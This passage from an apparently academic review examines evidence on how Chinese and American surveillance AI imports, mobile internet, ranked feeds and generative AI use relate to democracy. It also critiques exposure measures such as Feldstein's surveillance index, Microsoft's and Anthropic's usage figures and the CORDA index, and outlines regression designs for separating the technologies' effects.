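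Autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese AI in years of unrest, but mature democracies did not. The first two groups did not buy measurably more of China's other advanced products in those years, so the pattern doesn't come from a general rise in trade with China.

The data are too limited to show that unrest affects governments' purchases of surveillance AI from China and the United States differently. The researchers conclude that governments facing unrest want Chinese AI in particular, because they found no significant rise in purchases from the United States. But the estimate for American AI is also positive, and its standard error is larger than the estimate.

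Yearly data also hide the order of events within a year. If a government signs a contract in February and protests begin in October, the study records a purchase in a year of unrest. The research on Chinese prefectures used quarterly data, which showed that purchases followed unrest. The cross-country study also defines unrest more broadly, counting 12 of the 20 event types in GDELT, a database of news events, including investigations and expressions of disapproval.

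### Imports and the quality of elections

The researchers next asked whether countries that bought AI during unrest went on to have worse elections. They built an index of election quality from 27 questions in NELDA, the dataset of individual elections, and calculated how much it changed in each country between 2005–2007 and 2018–2020. In simplified form, they estimated

Change in election quality = *a* + *b* × (AI deals with China in years of high unrest)

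Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, *b* was −0.556, with a standard error of 0.209. Election quality therefore fell by 0.556 more in countries with one standard deviation more of these deals. That is a big difference, since the index has a standard deviation of about 0.6 among such countries. The plausible range for *b* is wide, though, from about −0.15 to −0.97.

The table gives this estimate and several variations, with standard errors in brackets. The controls are total AI imports, total unrest, total trade and GDP.

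| Importers and type of deal | Outcome | Without controls | With all controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies and weak democracies, from China | Election quality | −0.556 (0.209) | −0.526 (0.209) |
| The same, smart-city deals only | Election quality | −0.206 (0.240) | −0.192 (0.217) |
| Autocracies and weak democracies, from the United States | Election quality | −0.671 (0.360) | −0.540 (0.335) |
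| Mature democracies, from China | Election quality | +0.091 (0.026) | +0.289 (0.255) |
| Autocracies and weak democracies, from China | Fairness questions only | +0.091 (0.340) | +0.105 (0.297) |
| The same | Media bias questions only | −0.357 (0.213) | −0.340 (0.247) |
| The same | Peacefulness questions only | −0.774 (0.197) | −0.806 (0.226) |
| The same | Election monitoring questions only | −0.473 (0.107) | −0.425 (0.116) |

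Elections did not get worse in mature democracies that bought the same technology during unrest, which fits the theory that the user's aims matter most. The decline among buyers of American AI is about as large as among buyers of Chinese AI, but the estimate is less certain. Ünver and Ertan similarly found, using data for 2010 to 2020, that the slide towards autocracy that commentators blame on Chinese AI also appears among countries that import AI from the United States. Their study isn't fully independent confirmation, because it also uses the Carnegie Endowment's data.

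The result for smart-city deals weakens the case that cameras caused the decline. If they did, these deals should have the strongest link with worse elections, because governments are most clearly the buyers in them. Instead, the link is less than half as strong as for all deals and could easily be zero.

The fall is also concentrated in two parts of the index: monitoring, such as whether the government let foreign observers in, and peacefulness, which covers riots after the vote and deaths around it. Peacefulness overlaps with unrest, which the study uses to decide which imports to count. A country that became more turbulent would tend to have more of its AI deals counted and less peaceful elections, even if the AI had no effect. Controlling for total unrest hardly changes the estimate, which counts against this explanation, but one total for the whole period is a crude control.

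The table shows no clear change on the questions about fairness, such as whether the government harassed the opposition or barred its leaders. A second analysis, which used yearly data on the same countries to examine election quality in the years after each purchase, had a different result. AI imports alone were not associated with worse elections, but imports combined with high unrest were, both overall and on the fairness questions.

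### Why the fall may not be an effect of the software

Beraja and colleagues suggest that the software purchases and the decline in elections may be "joint outcomes" of governments' efforts to gain more political control. They do not claim that the software made elections worse. For example, a president who fears losing power might buy cameras, turn away election observers and arrest organisers in the same year, and elections would be worse even without the cameras.

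Buying AI can be strongly associated with declining election quality even if the AI has no effect, because governments that crack down on their opponents may also be more likely to buy it. Suppose ten governments crack down, election quality falls by 0.5 in each country, and eight of the ten buy surveillance AI. Ten other governments don't crack down and their election quality stays the same, but two of them buy AI to manage traffic. Election quality then falls by an average of 0.4 among the ten buyers and 0.1 among the ten non-buyers, a difference of 0.3 that the AI didn't cause.

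The study offers some evidence for this reading. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, as one would expect if their governments were using every available means to tighten control. Chinese investment in their roads and buildings did not rise in those years, so a general increase in Chinese involvement is not the explanation. The pattern is similar for American AI, which also suggests that the buyers' intentions matter more than the supplier.

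None of this proves that the software had no effect. If cameras helped a government identify protest organisers, they could have made the crackdown more effective. To measure this effect, researchers would need countries that bought cameras for reasons unrelated to their politics, and the trade data do not provide such cases.

In the paper, one of the 21 countries that imported more Chinese AI than the median during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If those six countries had been divided between the groups at random, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about one time in five. Heavy importers may also have been firmer autocracies to begin with.

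The summary that Beraja and colleagues published with the 2023 version of their paper says that exporting surveillance AI can "enhance and beget more autocracies abroad", which is a stronger claim than their analysis supports. Ünver and Ertan are more sceptical and conclude that Chinese exports do not correspond to democratic decline among importers.

Measuring one technology also does not hold the others constant. Between 2008 and 2021, most of the countries in the trade data gained smartphones and social media as well as cameras. If online anger led to protests and governments then bought cameras, smartphones and social media would account for some of the decline associated with the cameras.

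### Mobile internet and confidence in governments

The closest thing to a worldwide study of platforms examines 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough to browse the web and watch videos on a phone. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Gallup asked, for example, whether people had confidence in their national government and whether corruption was widespread in it.

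Because networks reached some regions years before others, the researchers could compare 2,232 regions instead of about a hundred countries. In the average region, 39% of people gained coverage over the decade. The researchers estimate that this increase lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from a mean of 51%, and raised the share who thought it corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77%. The result holds when they compare only regions of the same country in the same year, so a national scandal, a change of president or a nationwide surveillance system can't explain it.

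The researchers found no fall in approval before 3G arrived, which suggests that phone companies did not build networks first in places that were already losing faith in the government. They also used lightning as an instrument for 3G coverage. Lightning causes power surges that make networks more expensive to run, so coverage spread more slowly where storms are frequent. The results agreed with those of the simpler comparison.

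Two other checks suggest that what people read and watched online lowered approval. 2G networks, which were of little use beyond calls and texts, did not lower it. 3G also did not change confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without going online.

The effect of 3G on government approval depended on the country. Approval did not fall where the government censored the internet. Elsewhere, it fell more if the government controlled newspapers and television, probably because the phone was then the only independent source of news. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval. Reports of corruption also changed opinions more in regions with 3G coverage. People seem to have lost confidence at least partly because they learned something true about their governments, and that kind of loss might strengthen democracy by discouraging corruption.

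The evidence from European elections is less reassuring. Guriev and colleagues studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 countries, where the share of people with 3G in an average region rose from 37% to 90%. They estimate that this expansion cut the governing party's vote by 4.7 percentage points and raised the vote for right-wing populists by 4.6 points and for left-wing populists by 3.6. Other opposition parties gained nothing. This suggests that voters did not simply learn that their government was corrupt, since any opposition party could have benefited from that.

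Ranked feeds might explain why only populists gained, but the study cannot test this because 3G brought all online services to phones at once. Its examples include a YouTube film about the Russian prime minister's corruption, Klaus Iohannis's 2014 Facebook campaign for the Romanian presidency, and false stories spread on WhatsApp before Brazil's 2018 election. YouTube and Facebook rank what people see, while WhatsApp delivers messages from other people. Differences in lightning can't separate the effects of these services, since lightning slows the arrival of all of them equally.

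The effect of 3G on approval was fairly stable from 2008 to 2017. Twitter switched to a ranked feed in 2016, so a large effect of ranking might have made the later years look different. The stability is only weak evidence against such an effect, however, because Facebook already ranked its feed for most of the period.

Guriev and colleagues mention a study by Fergusson and Molina, who found that when Facebook added a language to its interface, protests increased in the countries where people speak it. This separates Facebook's effect from that of the rest of the internet, but doesn't separate the effect of its ranking from that of its groups, messages and event pages. The result also supports the possibility that social media contributed to the unrest in the trade data.

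### Whether democracy shapes the use of AI

Any study that relates AI to democracy has to consider that people in less democratic countries may take up AI more readily. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) tested whether people in those countries are more willing to accept it. They compared each country's average answers in a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, published by the accounting firm KPMG, with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index.

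People in less democratic countries accepted AI more, trusted it more and thought it more trustworthy. Democracy scores alone accounted for almost half of the variation in acceptance between countries. Part of the difference comes from age, education, income and knowledge of AI. After allowing for these, a country five points higher on the ten-point democracy index still scored slightly lower on acceptance, by about 0.2 points. The gap in trust was no longer statistically significant.

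Kiss and Rosa-García suggest one reason may be that people used to opaque decisions by officials are less bothered by opaque decisions by machines. People in an autocracy may also be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes, in which case the survey would overstate their enthusiasm.

The researchers repeated the analysis with democracy scores from 2017 and got similar results. They argue that the AI boom can't have produced the pattern by weakening democracy, because it came later. This argument holds for chatbots, which hardly anyone used in 2017, but not for ranked feeds or police software, which were already widespread. The survey asked about AI in general, so the answers do not show which technology people had in mind.

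Kiss and Rosa-García think that AI may affect institutions and that institutions may affect how willingly people accept AI. They could not test this with one survey of 47 countries. If acceptance influences how much people use AI, a study that finds more AI in less democratic countries may have cause and effect reversed.

The problem would be especially awkward for research on generative models because ChatGPT became available in many countries at nearly the same time. Year fixed effects would therefore absorb most of the effect of its arrival. Researchers would have to rely on differences in adoption, which may themselves depend on how democratic each country is. The studies above provide little evidence on generative models because the 3G and trade data end before ChatGPT's release, and Chehoudi's data include only about a year after it.

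### Fewer recorded failures in digital governments

Democracies with similar institutions should be easier to compare. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) studied when AI failures became public in ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, which collects reports from the media and other public sources, recorded any failure in a country in a given year. The predictor is the country's United Nations score for online government services, which runs from 0 to 1.

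A 0.1 rise in that score was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded failure the following year, with a standard error of about five points. A second method found an association in the same direction, but it could use only the six countries that had failures in some years and not in others. In years when countries recorded failures, better online services were not associated with fewer failures per person.

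Niu suggests that digital administrations may deal with errors internally, so that fewer become public and citizens have less to challenge. But a government that hides its failures would have the same public record as one that prevents them, and Niu accepts that the data cannot distinguish between the two. Two scandals show that a lack of reported failures can be misleading. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically sent welfare recipients demands for money and left them to prove that they did not owe it. In the Netherlands, officials pursued parents over childcare benefits. Both countries score very highly for digital government, but the harm in both built up for a long time before the public noticed.

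The finding needs more support. The United Nations publishes its score only every two years, so the yearly data contain fewer separate measurements than they appear to. Niu also controlled for a steady trend over time instead of using year fixed effects, so the analysis would not account for a sudden worldwide increase in reported failures after ChatGPT's release.

The study's measure of exposure reflects digital government rather than AI use. A country can put its tax forms online without using any of the four technologies, and its police can use facial recognition while the tax office still sends letters. The study does show a problem with comparing countries by their reported AI incidents. If digital governments are better at keeping failures out of the news, these counts will make some countries look less exposed to AI than they are.

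## Measures of how exposed each country is

Measures of a country's exposure to each technology are much scarcer than measures of democracy. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes a dataset covering 202 countries and territories up to 2025. No dataset on feeds, police software or chatbots has nearly that coverage.

### What a good measure needs

A measure can help separate the technologies' effects only if it covers one technology at a time. It should also record how much a country uses the technology, because a yes-or-no measure gives the same value to a police force with one camera van and a force with a camera on every corner. Suppose every 1,000 cameras prevent one protest a year, and that five countries have 100 cameras each and five have 50,000 each. A yes-or-no comparison with countries that have no cameras would put the average effect at about 25 fewer protests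 a year, but the true effect would be 0.1 fewer in each of the first five countries and 50 fewer in each of the others.

A study that uses country fixed effects needs yearly values of exposure, because it relies on changes within each country over time, which a single snapshot can't show. Wide coverage matters because countries are rarely missing by chance. Closed governments publish less, and the results of a study that leaves them out will apply mostly to democracies.

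Finally, the measure must not include any part of the political outcome. If press freedom lowers a country's exposure score, for example, the score will be associated with democracy regardless of the technology's effect.

### Police software

The widest survey of police technology is the Carnegie Endowment's AI Global Surveillance Index. For *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2019) searched news reports, company documents and other public sources country by country and found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Smart-city platforms were in use in 56 countries, facial recognition in 64 and smart policing in 52. *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) found such technology in 97 of 179 countries, with smart-city platforms in 64, facial recognition in 78 and smart policing in 69. It also added a category for government monitoring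 of social media, which it found in 38 countries.

These categories do not quite match the technologies. In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, Feldstein defines smart policing to include software for crime forecasting, investigations and even sentencing. A smart-city platform may or may not include facial recognition.

The categories also overlap heavily. In 2019 all but 11 of the 75 countries had facial recognition, so at most 11 could have had smart policing without it. Likewise, at most 23 had facial recognition without smart policing. In 2022 at most 19 countries had only smart policing of the two, and at most 28 had only facial recognition. A study could separate the effects of the two technologies only by using these countries and any that adopted them at different times.

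The index records whether public sources document a technology, not how much of it there is. Feldstein deliberately left out a scale because so little is known about how governments use these systems that any score would partly reflect the researcher's opinions. A country can also have a system that has little effect. Feldstein notes that the government installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore, Pakistan, in 2016, and that crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat over the next several years. A smart-city project in Kenya had barely started after thirteen years. People Feldstein consulted in the Philippines called the government's Chinese equipment largely "security theater".

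A camera that recognises nobody may still keep people away from a protest if they believe it works. For studying effects on protest, a survey of what people believe about the cameras might therefore be a better measure of exposure than a count of working ones.

The 22 extra countries in the second edition are not necessarily new adopters, so comparing the two editions may not show how much adoption grew. The second edition had an extra category and three more years of sources. In 2019 Feldstein also had hints of AI surveillance in Hungary, Belarus and six other countries, but too little evidence to include them. If journalists later documented AI surveillance in one of these countries, it would look like a new adopter even if it had already been using the technology in 2019.

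The number of countries found to have AI surveillance could depend heavily on how thoroughly researchers search. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018*, which covered the year to May 2018, identified AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies in 18 of 65 countries. A year later, Feldstein found it in 47 of the same 65. A more thorough search probably explains much of the rise, since 29 countries are unlikely to have bought their first such system in about a year, though Feldstein treats the rise as a sign of rapid spread.

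The index can also understate exposure in countries without a free press. In 2019 it showed AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. Democracies may really use more of it, because many are rich, but their journalists can also find out more. Suppose ten countries have a free press and ten do not, and five in each group use AI surveillance. If reporters discover all five systems in the first group but only three in the second, the index will show 50% for the first group and 30% for the second.

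Trade records give better information on timing. The database that Beraja and colleagues used to link unrest with purchases of surveillance AI lists the year of each deal. It is also fairly thorough. The researchers checked by hand 206 Google documents that their software had rejected and found only two real deals.

The database seldom gives the size of a deal. Among the large economies in the data, mature democracies averaged 18.2 import deals and the others 8.5, so a simple count would make democracies look about twice as exposed. The database also includes sales to private companies, because some of these companies work for governments. Imports leave out whatever a government buys at home, such as the thousands of contracts that China's police signed with Chinese companies.

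A few police forces publish figures that would make a much better measure. London's police scanned about three million faces in a year, or roughly one for every three residents. Most forces don't report scans per resident. If all of them did, researchers could compare countries directly and follow them over time.

### Feeds

No public dataset appears to record how many people in each country use a ranked feed. The obvious substitute is the number of platform users per head, which advertisers and market research firms estimate for most countries. But this figure counts everyone with an account, including people who use the chronological feed. It would also count people as exposed before a platform began ranking its feed, as with Twitter users in 2015.

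Multiplying the share of people on a platform by the share of its users on the ranked feed would fix part of this. About 21% of American adults use X, and 76% of the active users Gauthier and colleagues recruited were on its ranked feed. If that sample is typical, about 16% of American adults see X's ranked feed. Nobody seems to have collected the share of users on the ranked feed for many countries or years. The result would also describe only current use. People who leave a ranked feed still follow the accounts they added there, so the number of years they spent on it may matter more.

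Adding up users across platforms also counts some people more than once. If 60% of a country's adults use Facebook, 40% Instagram and 30% TikTok, the total is 130%, although perhaps 70% use at least one of them. Companies count accounts on their own platforms and cannot see who also uses a rival's. Surveys of individuals can measure this overlap, but they are expensive to run in many countries every year.

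Politics can also affect the number of users directly. A government that blocks Facebook before an election reduces its citizens' exposure to Facebook's ranking, and a researcher might then conclude that less exposure to feeds goes with worse elections. Users may also move to a domestic platform that ranks posts. Chinese people have almost no exposure to Facebook but a great deal to Douyin.

The European Union has the most reliable figures. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish their user numbers for each member state. It also requires them to offer at least one version of their recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. Researchers could closely estimate the share of users on the ranked feed if platforms also had to report how many people choose that version, but the law does not require this. The reports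 also cover only 27 countries, almost all of them democracies, and began in 2023.

V-Dem's Digital Society Survey goes back to 2000 and covers most of the world, but it doesn't measure whether software ranks what people see. Experts rate such things as how far a government censors the internet, whether it monitors political content on social media and how often parties spread false information. Much of this describes how a government treats its critics. The ratings also come from the same kind of expert judgement as V-Dem's democracy scores. An expert who thinks a country is becoming authoritarian may mark down both its elections and its internet, and the two would then be associated even if neither affected the other.

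### Generative models

Data on generative models have improved quickly. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in the first quarter of the year. The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States, which ranked 21st. The second-quarter edition, published in September, covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that the share had risen to 18.8% worldwide and 73.3% in the Emirates.

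Microsoft cannot observe most of these people directly. According to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), Microsoft's estimate starts from anonymised data on more than a billion Windows devices. The company then adjusts it for internet access, population and the use of other devices.

The adjustment matters most where few people own a computer. In a hypothetical country, ten in every 100 adults use a Windows computer, four of those ten use a chatbot, and the other 90 adults have only phones. If phone owners are half as likely as computer users to use a chatbot, 22% of adults use one. If they are a tenth as likely, about 8% do. Microsoft's method is surely more careful than this example, but its estimate for such a country still depends heavily on what it assumes about phone use.

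Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) lists other limits. Countries without enough data get a regional average, so any change in their figures reflects changes in neighbouring countries. Coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Yet Microsoft puts Iran (up 31%) and Russia (up 25%) among the 15 economies where use has grown fastest since the first half of 2025. The measure covers only selected websites and apps, and leaves out AI built into other software. It also counts someone who used a tool once the same as someone who uses it all day.

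The biggest limitation for now is how little time the data cover. Microsoft's series starts in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, and V-Dem's latest scores are for the same year. With only one year of overlap, researchers can't yet use country fixed effects to relate the two.

Anthropic measures the amount of use instead of the number of users. Its usage index, in a September 2025 report covering more than 150 countries, is

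Usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age people

A country with 2% of the people and 1% of the use scores 0.5. In that report Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. If use doubled everywhere, no score would change, but year fixed effects would remove worldwide growth anyway.

Claude is only one product, and not the most widely used. Anthropic's and Microsoft's figures agree fairly well for some countries. Singapore's figure was about 1.6 times Canada's in Anthropic's 2025 report and about 1.7 times in Microsoft's data for the second half of that year. The two sources differ more on Australia. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reported in July that Australians used Claude more than six times as much as the country's population would predict, the highest ratio in the world, while Microsoft ranked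 Australia 11th. This may be because Australians prefer Claude, or because a modest number of them use it very heavily. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia, so its index is weakest where a political study would most need contrast.

The OECD analysis *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses web traffic data from the analytics company Similarweb, which researchers can use to check the AI companies' own figures. The data probably miss many people who use chatbots only through a phone app, and they place anyone who connects through a VPN server in another country in the wrong country.

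All these measures rise with national income. Anthropic (2026) finds that differences between countries in the use of Claude are "well-explained by GDP per capita". In Microsoft's data, the gap between the richer Global North and the Global South grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 in early 2026. Rich countries are more often democracies, so a simple comparison would probably show more chatbot use in more democratic countries. A study based on attitudes might find the opposite, since Kiss and Rosa-García found that people in less democratic countries accept AI more readily.

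The number of users in a country is a poor measure of its exposure to some political effects. A legislator can receive 1,000 generated letters even if none of her constituents use chatbots, since the letters may come from another country. Counts of generated content, such as Livernoche and colleagues' count of deepfakes in Canada, measure this kind of exposure better, but they exist for few countries.

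### Scores for AI as a whole

Pooled scores usually measure a country's capacity to make or use AI. *Government AI Readiness Index 2022* (2022) rates how prepared governments are to use AI in public services. A government can be well prepared and have no facial recognition. InfoQ (2022) describes Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which compares 29 countries on 23 metrics. Such tools use figures for patents, private investment and skilled workers, which show where companies develop AI, although the people exposed to it may live elsewhere. For example, Beraja and colleagues' trade data include software that an Israeli company sold to Brazil's federal police in 2020. A patent count would attribute that technology to Israel, but the police used it to investigate people in Brazil.

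Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) has separate indices for AI breakthroughs, infrastructure and use. The index in CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2023) ranks 75 countries on their AI policies and practices, judged by democratic values, so a country's score partly reflects how democratic it is.

CORDA, a pilot index from 2026, scores 27 countries on how well they could withstand democratic backsliding that AI makes worse. A higher score means a country is less vulnerable. The index combines 29 indicators about AI with 88 about the general health of democracy, and groups them under five "drivers": economic inequality, the information environment, splits among elites, the state's capacity to regulate, and polarization.

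| Measure | One technology? | Records how much? | Yearly? | Coverage | Free of the political outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldstein's surveillance index | Nearly, but smart policing is broader than forecasts | No | No, 2019 and 2022 only | 179 countries | Mostly, but depends on open reporting |
| Trade deals (Beraja and colleagues) | No, surveillance AI in general | Number of deals, seldom their size | Yes, 2008–2021 | 136 importing countries | Mostly |
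| Platform users per head | No, includes unranked use | People, not time | Yes | Most countries | Mostly, but governments can block platforms |
| Share of users on a ranked feed | Yes | Yes | No | A few surveys | Yes |
| EU platform reports | No, includes unranked use | People, not time | Yes, since 2023 | 27 countries | Yes |
| Digital Society Survey | No | Experts' ratings | Yes, since 2000 | Most countries | No |
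| Microsoft's share of AI users | Yes | People, not time | Since 2025 | 147 economies | Mostly, but weak in some autocracies |
| Anthropic's usage index | Yes, but one product | Yes, relative to population | Since 2025 | Over 150 countries | Mostly, but missing some autocracies |
| Readiness, patents, investment and talent | No | Capacity, not use | Usually | From 29 countries upwards | Varies |
| CORDA | No | Vulnerability, not use | No, one pilot | 27 countries | No |

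### Why CORDA cannot explain democracy scores

Denmark has the highest CORDA score, at 86.2, and China the lowest, at 28.6. The top ten countries are all liberal democracies. A researcher who regressed V-Dem's democracy scores on CORDA would therefore find a very strong association, and could easily report that vulnerability to AI goes with less democracy.

That result would be circular, because three quarters of CORDA's indicators describe the health of democracy to begin with. Suppose AI has no effect on politics whatsoever. Each country's index is one quarter an AI score and three quarters a general score, roughly the split between 29 and 88. The two scores are unrelated and vary equally, and the general score is simply the country's democracy score. The correlation between the index and democracy is then

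0.75 ÷ √(0.75² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.95

The index would account for 90% of the differences in democracy between countries, even though AI had no effect on democracy. The figure for CORDA would differ, because its indicators are not copies of a democracy score and it averages them within the five drivers. Fixed effects would not remove the problem, since a country whose institutions got worse would also get a worse index.

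CORDA goes further and builds in the assumption that AI becomes dangerous at a lower level in autocracies than in democracies. It includes the general indicators so that an autocracy would score worse than a democracy with the same level of AI. The assumption may be correct, but using the index to test it would be circular, because the scores already depend on it.

CORDA is meant to draw attention to countries at risk, and for that purpose it makes sense to include the state of a country's institutions. A researcher interested in the effects of AI could drop the 88 general indicators and keep the 29 about AI, but those are sorted by type of harm instead of by technology. Feeds come under polarization and generated content under the information environment. Surveillance has no driver of its own and is mentioned only as a subject for later work.

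### How New Zealand fell from 10th to 19th

CORDA's rankings also depend on how its creators rescaled the indicators, which are in different units, to make them comparable. They gave the lowest country on each indicator the minimum score and the highest country the maximum. Suppose platform use ranges from 20% to 70% across the 27 countries. On a scale from 0 to 100, a country at 60% scores 80. If the index later expands to include a country at 95%, the country at 60% scores only 53.

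They also leave missing indicators out of a country's average. A country with scores of 20, 60 and 70 averages 50, but if it never published the figure behind the 20, it would average 65. A country could therefore look safer than it is if its government withholds unfavourable figures.

The method of combining the five drivers made the most difference. CORDA uses the arithmetic mean, so a strong driver can make up for a weak one. The alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, giving more weight to the lowest score. A country with four drivers at 85 and one at 35 scores 75 on the arithmetic mean but about 71 on the geometric mean, while a country with all five at 73 scores 73 on both, so the two countries swap ranks depending on the method.

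| | Drivers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 85, 85, 85, 85, 35 | 75 | 71 |
| Second country | 73, 73, 73, 73, 73 | 73 | 73 |

A country with one score well below its others tends to rank higher on the arithmetic mean than on the geometric mean. New Zealand, whose polarization score is low compared with its other scores, ranks 10th of 27 on the arithmetic mean and 19th on the geometric mean. Polarization is the weakest driver for every country in the top two thirds of the ranking, so the choice of mean could change the ranks of other democracies too.

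Neither mean is wrong, and V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index combines an average with a product because both approaches seem reasonable. CORDA's own tests of different weights, rescaling and treatment of missing data almost always left the ranking intact. But if a study used CORDA to split countries into a more vulnerable half and a less vulnerable half, New Zealand's half would depend on which mean the study used.

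## How a study could tell the effects apart

If researchers had a separate measure of each country's exposure to each of the four technologies, they could estimate all four effects together. For country *i* in year *t*, the regression would be

Score(*i*, *t*) = *b*₁ × Feeds(*i*, *t* − 1) + *b*₂ × Forecasts(*i*, *t* − 1) + *b*₃ × Faces(*i*, *t* − 1) + *b*₄ × Generated(*i*, *t* − 1) + *c* × Controls(*i*, *t* − 1) + Country(*i*) + Year(*t*) + Error(*i*, *t*)

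| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Score | A rating of one institution, such as V-Dem's component for freedom of association |
| Feeds | Share of adults who use a ranked feed |
| Forecasts | Share of residents in areas where police patrol by software forecast |
| Faces | Number of faces that police cameras scan per resident |
| Generated | Share of adults who use an LLM, or a count of generated political content |
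| *b*₁ to *b*₄ | Change in the score that goes with one more s.d. of that technology, if the other three stay the same |
| Controls | Other changing conditions that could affect both exposure and the score, such as income per person |
| Country | The fixed effect for each country |
| Year | The fixed effect for each year |
| Error | Everything else that affects the score |

Each exposure is measured a year before the outcome because institutions take time to respond. The lag also rules out some reverse causation, though a government can buy cameras a year before a crackdown it has already planned.

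Researchers should not control for the steps through which a technology affects institutions. If cameras weaken a legislature by keeping protesters at home, controlling for the number of protests would remove the effect the researchers want to measure. They should also calculate margins of error by country, because a country's errors in successive years resemble each other.

With the fixed effects included, the estimate of *b*₃ uses only changes over time. A country that had the same number of cameras throughout serves only as a comparison. The estimate depends on countries whose use grew faster or slower than the world average, and on whether their other exposures grew at the same pace.

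### What goes wrong when exposures rise together

All the numbers in these examples are invented.

Suppose a researcher averages the four exposures into one AI score, where each exposure has an s.d. of 1 and every pair is equally correlated. When a country's AI score is one point higher, its exposure to each technology is on average one s.d. higher, so the slope on the AI score is the sum of the four effects, *b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃ + *b*₄. If facial recognition lowers the institutional score by 0.3, generative models raise it by 0.3 and the other two do nothing, the slope is zero despite two large effects.

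A study of only one technology can mistake another technology's effect for its own. Suppose only facial recognition matters, with an effect of −0.3, and its correlation with generative AI use is 0.8. Countries with one s.d. more generative AI use then have, on average, 0.8 s.d. more facial recognition, so their scores are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 lower. A researcher who looked only at generative AI would find an effect of −0.24 when the true effect is zero, and more data would make that estimate more precise without removing the bias.

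Including both technologies in the regression removes this bias but makes the estimates less certain. If the correlation between two exposures is 0.9, only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variation in one is independent of the other. The standard errors are then 1 ÷ √0.19, or about 2.3 times, as large as they would be if the exposures were unrelated. The researcher would need about five times as much data to make up for this.

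| Correlation between two exposures | Standard errors multiplied by | Data needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 times |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 5.3 times |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 10.3 times |

Poor measurement can bring the bias back. Suppose again that only facial recognition matters and that its correlation with generative AI use is 0.8, but half the variation in the measure of facial recognition is random error, while the measure of generative AI use is exact. A regression on both measures would estimate effects of about −0.11 for facial recognition and −0.18 for generative AI. Most of the estimated harm would then be assigned to the technology with the better data. At present, far more countries have yearly data on chatbot use than on face scans.

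### Finding changes in one technology at a time

Researchers can also look for comparisons in which only one technology changes. They could start with outcomes that only one technology should affect. Facial recognition cameras can identify people at a march but not people signing an online petition. If both marches and petitions became rarer after police bought the cameras, a general crackdown would be a more likely explanation than the cameras.

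The dates when a technology arrived can help a study isolate its effects if they differ between places. ChatGPT's launch is of little use for this because it reached many countries at once. Police forces adopted facial recognition at different times, and Johnson and colleagues used those dates in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*.

Such comparisons can mislead if effects grow over time. Suppose a city adopts facial recognition in 2010 and its murder rate then falls by one point every year because of it. Another city adopts it at the start of 2015, with the same effect. Over 2015 and 2016 both rates fall by two points, so a researcher who used the early adopter as a comparison would find no effect. Johnson and colleagues found larger reductions in violence in cities that adopted earlier, so the risk is realistic. A study can avoid it by comparing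 new adopters only with cities that have not yet adopted.

Another check is to compare AI with other technologies, as Beraja and colleagues did for trade in surveillance software. Researchers who link cameras to declining protest could test whether new patrol cars, which cannot identify anyone, are also linked to it.

Comparing regions within one country holds the national government constant and provides many more cases, as Beraja and colleagues showed with Chinese prefectures. Such comparisons are less useful for studying parliaments and national courts, which all the regions share.

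Sudden rule changes can act as natural experiments. Researchers compare how an outcome changes in a place with a new rule and in a similar place without one, a method called difference-in-differences. If protest attendance falls by 20% in a city that allows live facial recognition and by 5% in a neighbouring city that does not, the estimated effect is a drop of 15 percentage points. The estimate is right only if attendance would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both cities.

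The method can work well for media. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2025) used 677,780 tweets from 146,633 users to examine how Twitter changed when the EU banned Russian state-backed news outlets in 2022. The ban reduced daily pro-Russian tweets per active user by 10.9%, with the largest reduction among users directly connected to the outlets. Other suppliers of the same content did not replace the banned outlets. Bans on whole platforms have been much harder to interpret.

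### India's TikTok ban

India banned TikTok in June 2020, two weeks after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on the border, with casualties on both sides. ISAS (2023) calls the ban ostensible retribution for the clash and notes that India also banned nearly 200 other Chinese apps. A border conflict can itself change support for a government, and India was also in the first months of the pandemic.

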